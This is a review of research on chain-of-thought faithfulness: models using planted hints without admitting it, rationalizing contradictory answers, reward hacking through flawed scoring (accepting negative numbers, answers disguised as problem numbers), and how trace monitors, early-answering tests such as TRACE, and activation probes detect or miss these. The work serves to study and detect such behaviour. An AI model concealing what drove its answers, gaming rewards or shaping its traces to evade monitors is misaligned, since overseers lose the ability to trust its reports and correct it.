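The study was meant to compare the median lengths of faithful and unfaithful traces, but it reports only one median for each model. Across models, length and faithfulness had no consistent relationship. The three models with the longest traces averaged about 69% faithfulness, and the three with the shortest averaged about 66%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because a model could write long, mostly faithful traces and still write longer ones in the few cases where it is unfaithful.

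The type of hint mattered a great deal, and so did the method of judging:

| Hint in *Lie to Me* | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to keywords and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question list it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
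| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's hint shows how much these rates depend on the method used to classify traces. Nearly all the traces that followed the hint mentioned the professor, but Sonnet judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A researcher comparing trace lengths would therefore get quite different groups from the two methods.

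The type of hint could therefore produce a difference in length by itself. Models are least likely to admit using a hint that tells them about an earlier answer. If they also wrote more with that hint than with a grading key, unfaithful traces would be longer overall.

#### Do current models still follow hints?

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models, and found that all of them still followed incorrect hints some of the time. It disputes Anthropic's documentation for several later models, which suggested that these tests had stopped working because the models no longer used the hints. Recent Claude models did follow incorrect hints less often than the older ones in Anthropic's paper. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often and rarely admitted it, although GPT-5 had been fairly open about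 it.

The post's experiments did not reproduce Anthropic's results for DeepSeek R1. R1 followed incorrect hints far less often and seemed much more faithful. Part of the difference probably comes from the judge, since Claude 3 Opus gave a faithfulness rate close to Anthropic's while the newer Opus 4.8 gave a higher one. *Lie to Me* also found a much higher rate for R1 than Anthropic's, at 74.8%. If judges disagree this much about which R1 traces are unfaithful, the difference in length between its faithful and unfaithful traces is uncertain too.

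Faithfulness is also harder to judge in newer closed models, because a hint missing from the summary of their reasoning might have been in the full trace.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested models without planted hints, which are unusual. It gave them 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether book A is longer than book B and whether B is longer than A. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. The models answered each question ten times.

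Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages each time. It usually put *The Great Hunt* at more than 800 pages when answering the first question, and always at about 600 when answering the second. Each trace looks sensible by itself, but together they suggest that the model was choosing facts to justify answering yes.

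The researchers flagged a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. They flagged about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. They think rationalization is a more likely explanation than the order of a question changing which facts the model recalls, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the model's internal activations before it began to reason.

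#### Were the contradictory answers longer?

The researchers concluded that length does not predict these contradictions. Responses to flagged questions averaged 1,610 characters, compared with 1,496 for the rest, and the correlation between response length and whether a question was flagged was 0.009 across all models.

Their figures suggest a stronger relationship within individual models. The correlation was positive for 12 of the 16 models and settings. Pooling the results probably hides this because reasoning models write more than other models but rarely contradict themselves.

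A correlation with a rare event also has to be small, even when the event is easy to predict. If *p* is the share of questions that were flagged and *ρ* is the rank correlation between length and being flagged, then

AUC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12 p (1 − p))

For DeepSeek R1, the length analysis included 26 flagged questions out of 9,668, so the flagged share *p* is about 0.0027. The rank correlation was only 0.078, but it gives an AUC of about 0.93 because so few questions were flagged. R1's responses to flagged questions were therefore usually longer. The same calculation gives 0.71 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini, which both had hundreds of flagged questions. It gives 0.34 for DeepSeek V3, so its flagged responses tended to be shorter.

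The figure for R1 is rough because it comes from only 13 pairs. It also doesn't show that rationalizing lengthened the traces. Every flagged pair includes a question that the model got wrong at least half the time, and models usually write more on questions they get wrong. To separate the effect of rationalizing from that of difficulty, researchers would have to compare flagged pairs with equally difficult pairs on which the model made errors but didn't lean towards yes or no.

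When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the number of questions flagged for contradictions rose from 4 to 18. Claude had declined to answer some questions for lack of information under the smaller budget, but with more tokens it wrote more and made up reasons for a yes or a no.

### Did the hint decide the answer in advance?

According to the nudging account, a hint influences the model at each step instead of fixing the answer in advance. The main evidence is an experiment in which a model continued from openings of hinted traces, copied into a prompt without the hint. One version, in *Thought Branches* (2025), used 40 problems on which a professor's hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each problem, the researchers took one trace that followed the hint without mentioning it and sampled 100 continuations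 from each opening.

Longer openings generally led to the hinted answer more often, so the words in the trace must have carried some of the hint's influence. But the model may already have chosen its answer when it wrote them, since an argument for a conclusion chosen in advance can also become more persuasive as it gets longer.

Nudging could explain why unfaithful traces are longer. Imagine that each step favours either A or B, and the model gives whichever answer more steps favour. Without a hint, each step has a 45% chance of favouring B, and a hint towards B raises this to 55%. With 21 steps, the hint raises the chance of answering B from about 32% to 68%. With 101 steps, the chance rises from about 16% to 84%. Real steps are not independent votes, but the example shows how a small bias can change more answers when the trace is long. The length would then be part of the reason the hint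 succeeded, not a sign that the model was working to cover up the hint's influence.

#### Separating the hint from the trace

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. They compared the probability of the hinted answer in three situations:

1. The prompt has no hint, and the trace is the one the model wrote without a hint.
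2. The prompt has the hint, but the trace is still the original one.
3. The prompt has no hint, but the trace is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint.

The direct effect is the increase in probability from the first situation to the second, and the indirect effect is the increase from the first to the third. If the probabilities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the direct effect would be 0.2 and the indirect effect 0.4.

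With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. When tags in the prompt gave the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which looks more like rationalization. In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, so the trace made the hinted answer less likely and can't have led the model to it.

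An indirect effect is ambiguous in the same way as the copied openings, because a persuasive defence of a fixed answer would also produce one. The negative result is more informative because it identifies a case where the written reasoning and the answer conflicted.

### Is an omission the same as a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's answer depends on a huge number of internal calculations, and a paragraph of English has to leave most of them out. A post called *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* makes a similar point about people, who never list everything that influenced a decision and aren't usually called deceptive for it.

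To test this, Zaman and Srivastava sampled each hinted prompt 128 times and asked how often at least one of several traces would admit the hint. If *n* traces follow the hint and *c* of them admit it, the chance of finding an admission among *k* traces is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. For one small Gemma model with a professor's hint, the average chance was close to 0.9 with 16 traces. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and for the tags and the black squares extra samples made little difference in any of the three.

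This shows that a model which omits a hint once may well mention it another time. But the measure can be high even when admissions are rare. If only 10 of 100 traces admit the hint, the formula still gives an 84% chance of finding at least one admission among 16, while someone who reads a single trace would miss the hint nine times out of ten. The judge in these experiments was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the traces it marked as admitting the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of the true admissions.

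Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader wants from the trace. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor reading a model's diagnosis wants to know whether it rests on the patient's symptoms or on a remark in the prompt, so leaving out the remark is a serious failure even if every sentence in the trace is true. An invented page count or a false case for fish is worse, and can't be excused as an omission.

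#### Hints that have to be worked out

Most of the hints in these tests name an answer, so a model can use them without writing anything down. Other clues take several steps to use. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had done so.

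Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that models may be unable to hide their real reasoning on harder tasks. Simple hints are therefore close to a worst case for detecting unfaithful reasoning by reading the trace. They also make it hard to detect by trace length, because copying the answer given in a hint takes no extra reasoning, so any extra length has to come from something else the model is doing.

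## Can cutting the reasoning short show that the answer came first?

A model that copies an answer from a hint can write just as much as one that works the answer out, so trace length is weak evidence of where the answer came from. Early answering, which makes the model answer from only part of its trace, is a more direct test. If the model gives its final answer before doing any of the work, it probably didn't need the rest of the trace to find it. The test has caught models copying planted answers when monitors that read the trace missed it. But models also reach their final answer early on questions they can answer without reasoning, so an early answer isn't enough to show that a model is rationalizing.

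### Cutting a trace sentence by sentence

Early answering comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The model tested was an assistant that predates reasoning models and wrote only about four sentences before each answer. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people called Huhulians own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. It restated both figures, multiplied them to get 7.2%, and chose option D.

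To test such a trace, the researchers removed all of it, then restored it one sentence at a time, asking the model for an answer at each stage. If the model picks D with no trace, the multiplication made no difference to its answer. If it picks D only after the multiplication is restored, it presumably needed that step.

They did this with 100 traces per question on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and recorded how often a shortened trace gave the same answer as the full one. They summarized the results as the area over that curve. An area of zero means that the model gave its final answer at every cut, and a larger area means that the answer depended more on the trace. Four of the eight sets show the range:

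| Questions | Area over the curve | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but hardly ever on easy science questions. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so it must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

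The researchers also inserted a mistake into the reasoning. When they changed 24% to 20% in the Huhulian trace, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and picked 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The eight sets of questions ranked in almost the same order on this test as on early answering.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc if the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. They point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. They had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't check which traces were faithful.

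#### Do better models reason less faithfully?

Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did on seven of the eight sets. Models also changed their answers less often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

But a model that gets 96% of questions right without a trace has few answers left for a trace to change. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that, after correcting for models' sensitivity to option order, this measure of unfaithfulness has a strong positive correlation with accuracy. The paper disputes that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful. This seems right, because the measure shows how much a model needed its trace, and a capable model needs it less often.

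### Turning early answers into a score

Wang and colleagues adapted early answering to detect reward hacking, on the theory that a model which exploits a flaw can earn the reward early in its trace. They call their method TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation:

1. Cut a finished trace at set percentages of its length.
2. At each cut, end the reasoning and make the model answer immediately.
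3. Score the answers with the same flawed reward that the model trained on, and take the average. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut. For code, they sampled one program and usually scored it by the share of tests it passed.
4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Compare this area with the model's average before training. If it is larger, label the response as hacking.

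Lanham and colleagues checked whether an early answer matched the final one, whereas TRACE checks whether the early answer would earn the reward. The difference matters when a flawed scoring program accepts any negative number as correct. A model exploiting that flaw might answer −3 at one cut, −10 at the next and −22 at the end, all of which earn full reward even though they don't match.

Suppose two traces are each 1,000 tokens long, and the researcher samples ten answers at each of five cuts (the numbers are invented):

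| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, trace A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average reward, trace B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.325 |

To get the area, average the rewards at the two ends of each quarter, then multiply by the quarter's width:

A = 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95

B = 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.75) = 0.325

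The area distinguishes the two traces, even though they have the same length and earn the same final reward. In trace A, the model could usually earn the reward before writing anything, while in trace B it needed most of its reasoning. If the model's average area before training was 0.4, TRACE would flag A but not B.

### Does TRACE catch models that cheat?

To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama models on tasks with deliberate flaws, and trained others on the same tasks without the flaws.

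| Task | Flaw in the prompt | Flaw in the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer appears before the problem, as if it were the problem's number | Any negative answer counts as correct |
| Code | The prompt contains the solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it if it does | Any program containing the word "else" passes |

In one mathematics problem, a horse earns carrots as it jumps around a chessboard and pays rent for each move. The prompt begins with "0.", which looks like a problem number but is the answer. The model calculated that the horse would earn 128 carrots, pay 126 and keep 2. It checked that the route was possible, but then concluded that the most the horse could earn was 0.

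The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned the flawed reward but failed a further check. For flaws in the prompt, they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed, as it should if it had been copying. For flaws in the scoring, they scored the same response again with the flaw removed.

#### The scores

The F1 score measures each detector's performance by combining precision, the share of flagged responses that are hacks, and recall, the share of all hacks that the detector flags.

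F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 100 hacks and a detector flags 80 responses, 60 of which are hacks, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Its F1 is therefore about 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that had trained on prompts containing the answer. A much larger monitor that read the traces levelled off at about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. In more realistic mathematics tests, where only a quarter of the training problems contained the answer or only half had the flawed scoring, TRACE still rose above 0.8 and beat the monitor.

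F1 is harder to interpret than AUC because it depends on how common hacks are. If half of the responses are hacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The monitor's 0.7 in mathematics may therefore be barely better than flagging everything, and TRACE's 0.6 in code may be no better. But both detectors judged the same responses, so TRACE's lead over the monitor is still informative.

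The negative-number flaw shows why monitors struggle. In one trace, the model concluded that the answer was 22, then gave −22. Apart from the minus sign, nothing in such a response looks like cheating. When the researchers cut these models' traces short, the early answers were consistently negative.

Monitors did better when models had to do some work to copy the answer. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced an answer such as 12 with a sum such as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, and when they did, they had to write out some of the calculation, which the monitor could detect. METR's finding about clues that take several steps to use, described in the previous section, is consistent with this. The simple shortcuts that are hard to detect by reading the reasoning are also the ones that let a model answer earliest.

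#### Trace length did no better than chance would suggest

Wang and colleagues also tracked trace length during training on mathematics problems that contained the answer. Length changed in much the same way in the hacking model and the non-hacking model. The TRACE score rose sharply in the hacking model once it began to copy the answer, and stayed low in the non-hacking model. This is good evidence that average length doesn't reveal whether a model has started to cheat, though the comparison doesn't test whether length could identify individual hacks.

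They also used the scores to look for an unknown flaw, by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model to compare them. The model correctly identified the answers disguised as problem numbers. However, the researchers' instructions had already mentioned that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the prompt, which made the task much easier than finding a flaw without that information.

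### Where the score can mislead

These experiments used small models and simple, planted flaws. Wang and colleagues expect real flaws to be subtler. Some of the programs that exploited the word "else" also made little sense, which would be unusual in a real product.

TRACE also needs a starting model that doesn't already copy answers. If it does, its average score before training will be high, and the scores of later hacks may not exceed it. The researchers suggest setting the threshold with a small set of problems they believe have no flaws.

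Overthinking causes the opposite error. Suppose an honest model solves a problem in 300 tokens and spends another 700 checking its work. It can still earn the reward if its reasoning is cut short anywhere after the first 30%, so its score is at least 0.7, even though it copied nothing. Comparing the model's scores before and after training on clean problems would show how much of a rise comes from overthinking, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested this correction.

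Some tasks don't require a trace. When the researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, it relied less on its trace, probably because it could guess from the options. One of their smallest models learned to exploit the flawed code scoring without writing any reasoning, so there was no trace to cut short. The researchers also expect a model penalized for a high TRACE score to learn to hide its shortcut until the end of the trace.

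#### Doing without the reward

TRACE needs a program that can score each early answer, and no such program exists for many real questions. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead compare early answers with the model's own final answer, much as Lanham and colleagues did. They gave a small Qwen model 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without the line "Hint: the answer is X", where X was correct. They cut the traces every 30 tokens, sampled five answers at each cut, and looked for the first cut where at least four matched the final answer.

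The median trace reached that point 72.7% of the way through without the hint and 3.2% of the way through with it. The timing separated hinted from unhinted traces with an AUC of 0.878. The AUC rose to 0.931 on the 40 problems that the model got right both with and without the hint, so the test wasn't just detecting mistakes.

The researchers originally expected honest traces to contain more backtracking, where the model moves away from its final answer before returning to it. A measure of this had an AUC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. Honest traces mostly just took longer to reach an answer.

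On some easy problems, the model settled on an answer early even without the hint. When it failed to use the hint, its trace often looked like an honest one. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend using the timing to choose traces for closer inspection, not as proof of hacking.

The hint also stays in the prompt when researchers cut the trace, so a model that was solving the problem honestly might copy it when forced to answer early. An early answer would then show only that the model could have used the hint. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by giving the hinted prompts to models whose training had no flaws to exploit. Those models still needed to work out the answer to earn the reward. But the hint was disguised as a problem number, and an open hint like the one Shen and colleagues used would be much harder to ignore.

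### Settling early on easy questions

In these experiments, researchers knew that a shortcut was available. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary questions and found that models often settle on an answer early even without a shortcut.

They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on MMLU, where questions mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions that require several steps. At many points in each trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: making the model answer early, using a probe to read the answer from its internal activations, and asking a monitor which answer, if any, the text so far had indicated.

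On MMLU, early answers and the probe usually matched the final answer from the beginning of the trace, long before the monitor could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods matched the final answer much less often at first and improved more gradually. The researchers call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, meaning that a model keeps writing out reasoning after its answer is internally fixed.

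To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose through the trace. The resulting rate is zero when both rose at the same speed, which means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The difference between easy and hard questions was very large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. Early answers showed a similar pattern. In a separate comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models derived from it, the probe generally detected the answer earlier in larger models, which fits with larger models storing more knowledge.

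The word "performative" sounds worse than what the rate measures. A monitor has nothing to read at the start of a trace, so it can't identify an answer the model already knows. A model could avoid a high rate on easy questions only by stating its answer in the first sentence.

#### A settled answer and a provisional one

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

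Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 favored an answer that would have been right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 of the trace, the model identified the difference between the two versions and changed its answer. Someone who cut the trace shortly before that step would have thought the decision was final. An early answer shows what answer the model would give if it had to stop there, but the model may change it if it continues.

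Visible hesitation was usually a sign of real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. About 2% of the steps in those traces showed DeepSeek-R1 reconsidering, backtracking or expressing a sudden realization, compared with 4.5% in the others. So models don't seem to express doubt without being uncertain very often, even when they write more than they need to.

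Boppana and colleagues also stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the discarded text was unnecessary for the answer, but the small loss in accuracy shows that some of it was needed.

### Checking each step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same behaviour in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions. At each step, they estimated the probability that the model internally assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed to that answer if the probability exceeded 30%. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps.

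In 58% of the mismatches the researchers recorded, the internal probability barely moved while the model kept writing, which they interpret as the model continuing after its answer has settled. Replacing the text of such steps with other text hardly changed accuracy. When they cut traces at such a step and made the model answer, it was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step.

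These results support the view that models often write text they don't need, but they are weaker evidence about when models commit:

- A random cut will sometimes come before the model has found the answer, so you would expect it to do worse than a cut made after the answer has settled.
- About 85% of the steps in question didn't come with what the study itself defines as premature convergence, where the model commits at least two steps before the text gives the answer. Some of the mismatches may therefore be cases where the correct answer had appeared in the text, perhaps as one option among several, before the model favoured it.
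- The estimate tracks only the correct answer. A model that settles early on a wrong answer and then defends it would count as uncommitted throughout, although this is the case that matters most for detecting rationalization.

The overall agreement figure of 61.9% was also almost unrelated to how often models committed early (a correlation of 0.05), so it doesn't measure early answering. Li and colleagues found that traces tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the two signs agreed least. One set of planning problems accounts for much of that relationship, but it is still a reason not to assume that a trace is useless because its timing doesn't match the model's internal state.

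### Knowing early and rationalizing

A model that knows the answer from the start can write a long, unnecessary trace without rationalizing, as long as the trace gives the right reasons for the answer.

Take the earlier question about which planet has the longest day, with a hint that an expert chose Venus. Suppose a model answers Venus and cites its slow rotation. It could have arrived there in at least four ways:

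| How the model reached its answer | Likely answer if cut at the start | Likely answer if the hint names Mercury instead |
|---|---|---|
| It already knew that Venus rotates most slowly | Venus | Venus |
| It copied the expert and then found reasons | Venus | Mercury |
| It compared the planets one by one | Uncertain | Venus |
| The hint tilted its reasoning a little at each step | Uncertain | Often Mercury |

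Changing the hint can distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that copies it, but cutting the trace short can't, because both would answer Venus immediately. A late answer doesn't rule out rationalization either. If the nudging account from the previous section is right, a hint can influence the answer gradually, so the model may leave the hint out of the trace without having decided early.

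Early answering is therefore most useful when the model is unlikely to know the answer. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 responses copy a hint and that all 100 settle on an answer early. If the problems are hard and 2% of the 900 honest responses also settle early, that adds 18, so about 85% of the early answers are copied. If the questions are easy and 80% of the honest responses settle early, that adds 720, so only about 12% of the early answers are copied. This probably explains much of why TRACE did so well in mathematics, where the small models could rarely guess the answers to difficult problems.

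#### When researchers choose the answer

Smaller models not specially trained to reason also often have an answer before they write anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of five such models from their internal activations just before the trace began. The probes' AUC was at least 0.988 on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism or whether a social interaction was acceptable, and ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic questions, where reasoning helped most.

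A misleading trace could still change these answers. On the anachronism questions, replacing the trace with an ellipsis rarely changed a model's answer, but when the researchers substituted a trace that argued for the wrong option, every model switched more than half the time.

The researchers then pushed the models' internal activations towards the opposite answer while the models were writing. One model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. It had answered correctly before, but now wrote that Messi was a basketball player and used this to justify the wrong answer. In other traces, the models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

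This is close to pure rationalization, since the researchers knew what had pushed the model to its answer and the trace didn't mention it. Cox and colleagues note that reasoning from an early answer may be useful when that answer is right. When it is wrong, reasoning this way leads the model to invent facts.

### Comparing the tests with known cases

Tests based on cutting or deleting text do badly at telling faithful traces from unfaithful ones, as we would expect if an early answer can come from either knowledge or rationalization.

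Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested early answering on pairs of explanations where they knew which one was faithful. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons, so each copy's explanation is unfaithful for the other. Early answering should score the faithful explanation higher, and it did so between 28.6% and 75.2% of the time across four tasks and two models, where guessing would give 50%. Only one of the eight results was well above 50%.

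Part of the problem may be that a sentence cut off in the middle is unusual text for a model, which alone could change its answer. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves and kept them short, so the results may not apply to the long traces of reasoning models.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used 633 traces that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. They tested a method related to early answering that deletes one step at a time and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. The unfaithful traces depended more on their steps, although in theory the faithful ones should, and the measure had an AUC of 0.349, clearly worse than guessing. A measure of how much the model's answer shifted from one step to the next was also worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.374. The number of steps in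 the trace was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.575.

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can often solve it again when a step is missing, so its answer hardly changes. A model that built an argument for an answer it couldn't otherwise reach has no other way to reach it. On this account, the deletion test makes competence look like unfaithfulness, which again confuses knowing an answer with rationalizing one.

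The labels are also weakened by the fact that the people who made them probably knew which answers were wrong. Assuming that every wrong answer was unfaithful gave an AUC of 0.696, and the only method the researchers tried that did better was having a language model read and judge the traces, at 0.771. But the deletion test also gave the opposite of the expected result in a separate set of traces, where a hint had changed the model's answer from wrong to right and the model hadn't mentioned the hint. That comparison also somewhat favours the researchers' explanation, because the honest traces all came from problems the model could solve without help.

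This result seems to conflict with TRACE, where copied answers appeared early and needed little of the trace. Some of the difference could come from whether the hint is still in the prompt. If the hint is still there, the model can copy the answer again wherever the trace is cut, so the trace looks unnecessary. Without the hint, the written argument may be all that still points to the hinted answer, and deleting part of it can stop the model from giving that answer.

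## Do reading the trace or probing the model work better than measuring effort?

Monitors and probes test for what produced an answer more directly than trace length or early answering does. In tests with planted hints, probes detected motivated answers better than a monitor did, but the probes had been trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of hint. Probes often do much worse on kinds of deception or unfaithfulness that weren't in their training data.

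### How a probe learns

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, the activations. A probe turns such a list into a score. Training one to detect motivated answers takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions with and without a hint, and label the answers by comparing them, as in the paired-prompt test.
2. Record the activations at a chosen layer and moment, such as just before the trace begins.
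3. Fit a formula that gives motivated cases high scores and the others low scores.
4. Test the formula on new questions.

The simplest formula is linear:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is zero. A case with activations of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 1.5, and one with 0.2 and 0.8 scores −0.4, so the probe ranks the first case as more likely to be motivated.

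Mirtaheri and Belkin mainly used a Recursive Feature Machine, a more flexible probe than a linear one. It scores a new case by its similarity to labeled cases. It then finds which directions in the activations affect the score most, gives them more weight when measuring similarity, and repeats this ten times. It generally beat a linear probe, most clearly before the trace began.

### Probes and a monitor on the same hints

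Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering academic subjects, algebra, school science and common sense. They used the three hints described earlier (the expert, the ready-made reply and the markup tag). For most sets they trained on 3,200 questions, with one hinted prompt per answer option, so four-option sets had 12,800 hinted prompts.

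The monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the whole trace, the answer and a description of the hint. It scored how likely the hint was to have motivated the answer. The probe and the monitor both had to separate motivated answers from aligned ones, where the model would have chosen the hinted option even without the hint.

Probes that read the activations before the trace began did about as well as the monitor did with the whole trace. Probes that read them at the end of the trace beat the monitor, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give the numbers. The AUCs it gives, 0.65 to 0.82, are for a different task, predicting before the trace began whether an answer would be motivated. In that task, the model might also resist the hint. A monitor can't make this prediction because there is no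 trace to read yet.

The comparison was generous to the monitor in one way, since a real monitor wouldn't know which part of the prompt to suspect. In other ways it favoured the probes:

- For two of the three hints, the test left out traces that mentioned the hint, which are the easiest for a monitor to catch.
- GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.
- Each probe trained on one model, one set of questions and one kind of hint, and its test used more of the same. The monitor had no examples to learn from.

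The result is good evidence that the activations contain information about the hint's influence that the trace leaves out. It doesn't show that a probe would detect a kind of hint it wasn't trained on.

#### The hint fades and returns

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. At the end of the trace, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, even though none of the traces used for the expert and markup hints mentioned the hint. Accuracy was also high when the model had rejected the hint, so finding the hint in a model's activations doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

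When Qwen answered academic questions that came with an expert's hint, probe accuracy followed a U shape over the trace. In one middle layer, it started at 0.99, fell close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, then rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The hint stays in the prompt and is available to the model at every step, so the dip doesn't mean that the model had lost it. The probe reads one token's activations at a time, and in the middle of a trace these may mostly relate to the next few words. When Boppana and colleagues tried to predict a model's final answer, linear probes that read a single token did little better than guessing, but probes that combined activations from many tokens worked well. A probe that combines tokens might also detect the hint in the middle of the trace.

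#### A signal before the first word

The earliest probes make their prediction before the model has written any of its trace. Some of what separates motivated answers from others is therefore already present at that point, and a difference in trace length could only be a later effect of it. A developer could also use these probes to stop the model before paying to generate a long rationalization.

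A probe's success in predicting the outcome doesn't show that the model has already chosen its answer. The models always picked their most probable token, so the prompt largely determined everything that came afterwards, including the length of the trace. A probe might predict the outcome from how unsure the model is, much as a teacher could guess which students will defer to an expert before they have thought about the question.

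Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to recognize answers that had changed to match a hint. Probes that saw only the question still reached AUCs of 0.646 and 0.664 in two models. The hinted and honest answers came from different questions, so the probes could have just learned which questions were hard. Mirtaheri and Belkin paired each question with hints toward every option, which made their probes less likely to rely on question difficulty, but the model's uncertainty could still have helped them.

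### When the trace persuades the monitor

A monitor can miss deception because the trace shows no sign of it. Gemini, for example, correctly predicted 97% of honest endings but only about 53% of deceptive ones. Howe and Carroll studied a worse failure, in which reading the trace misleads the monitor.

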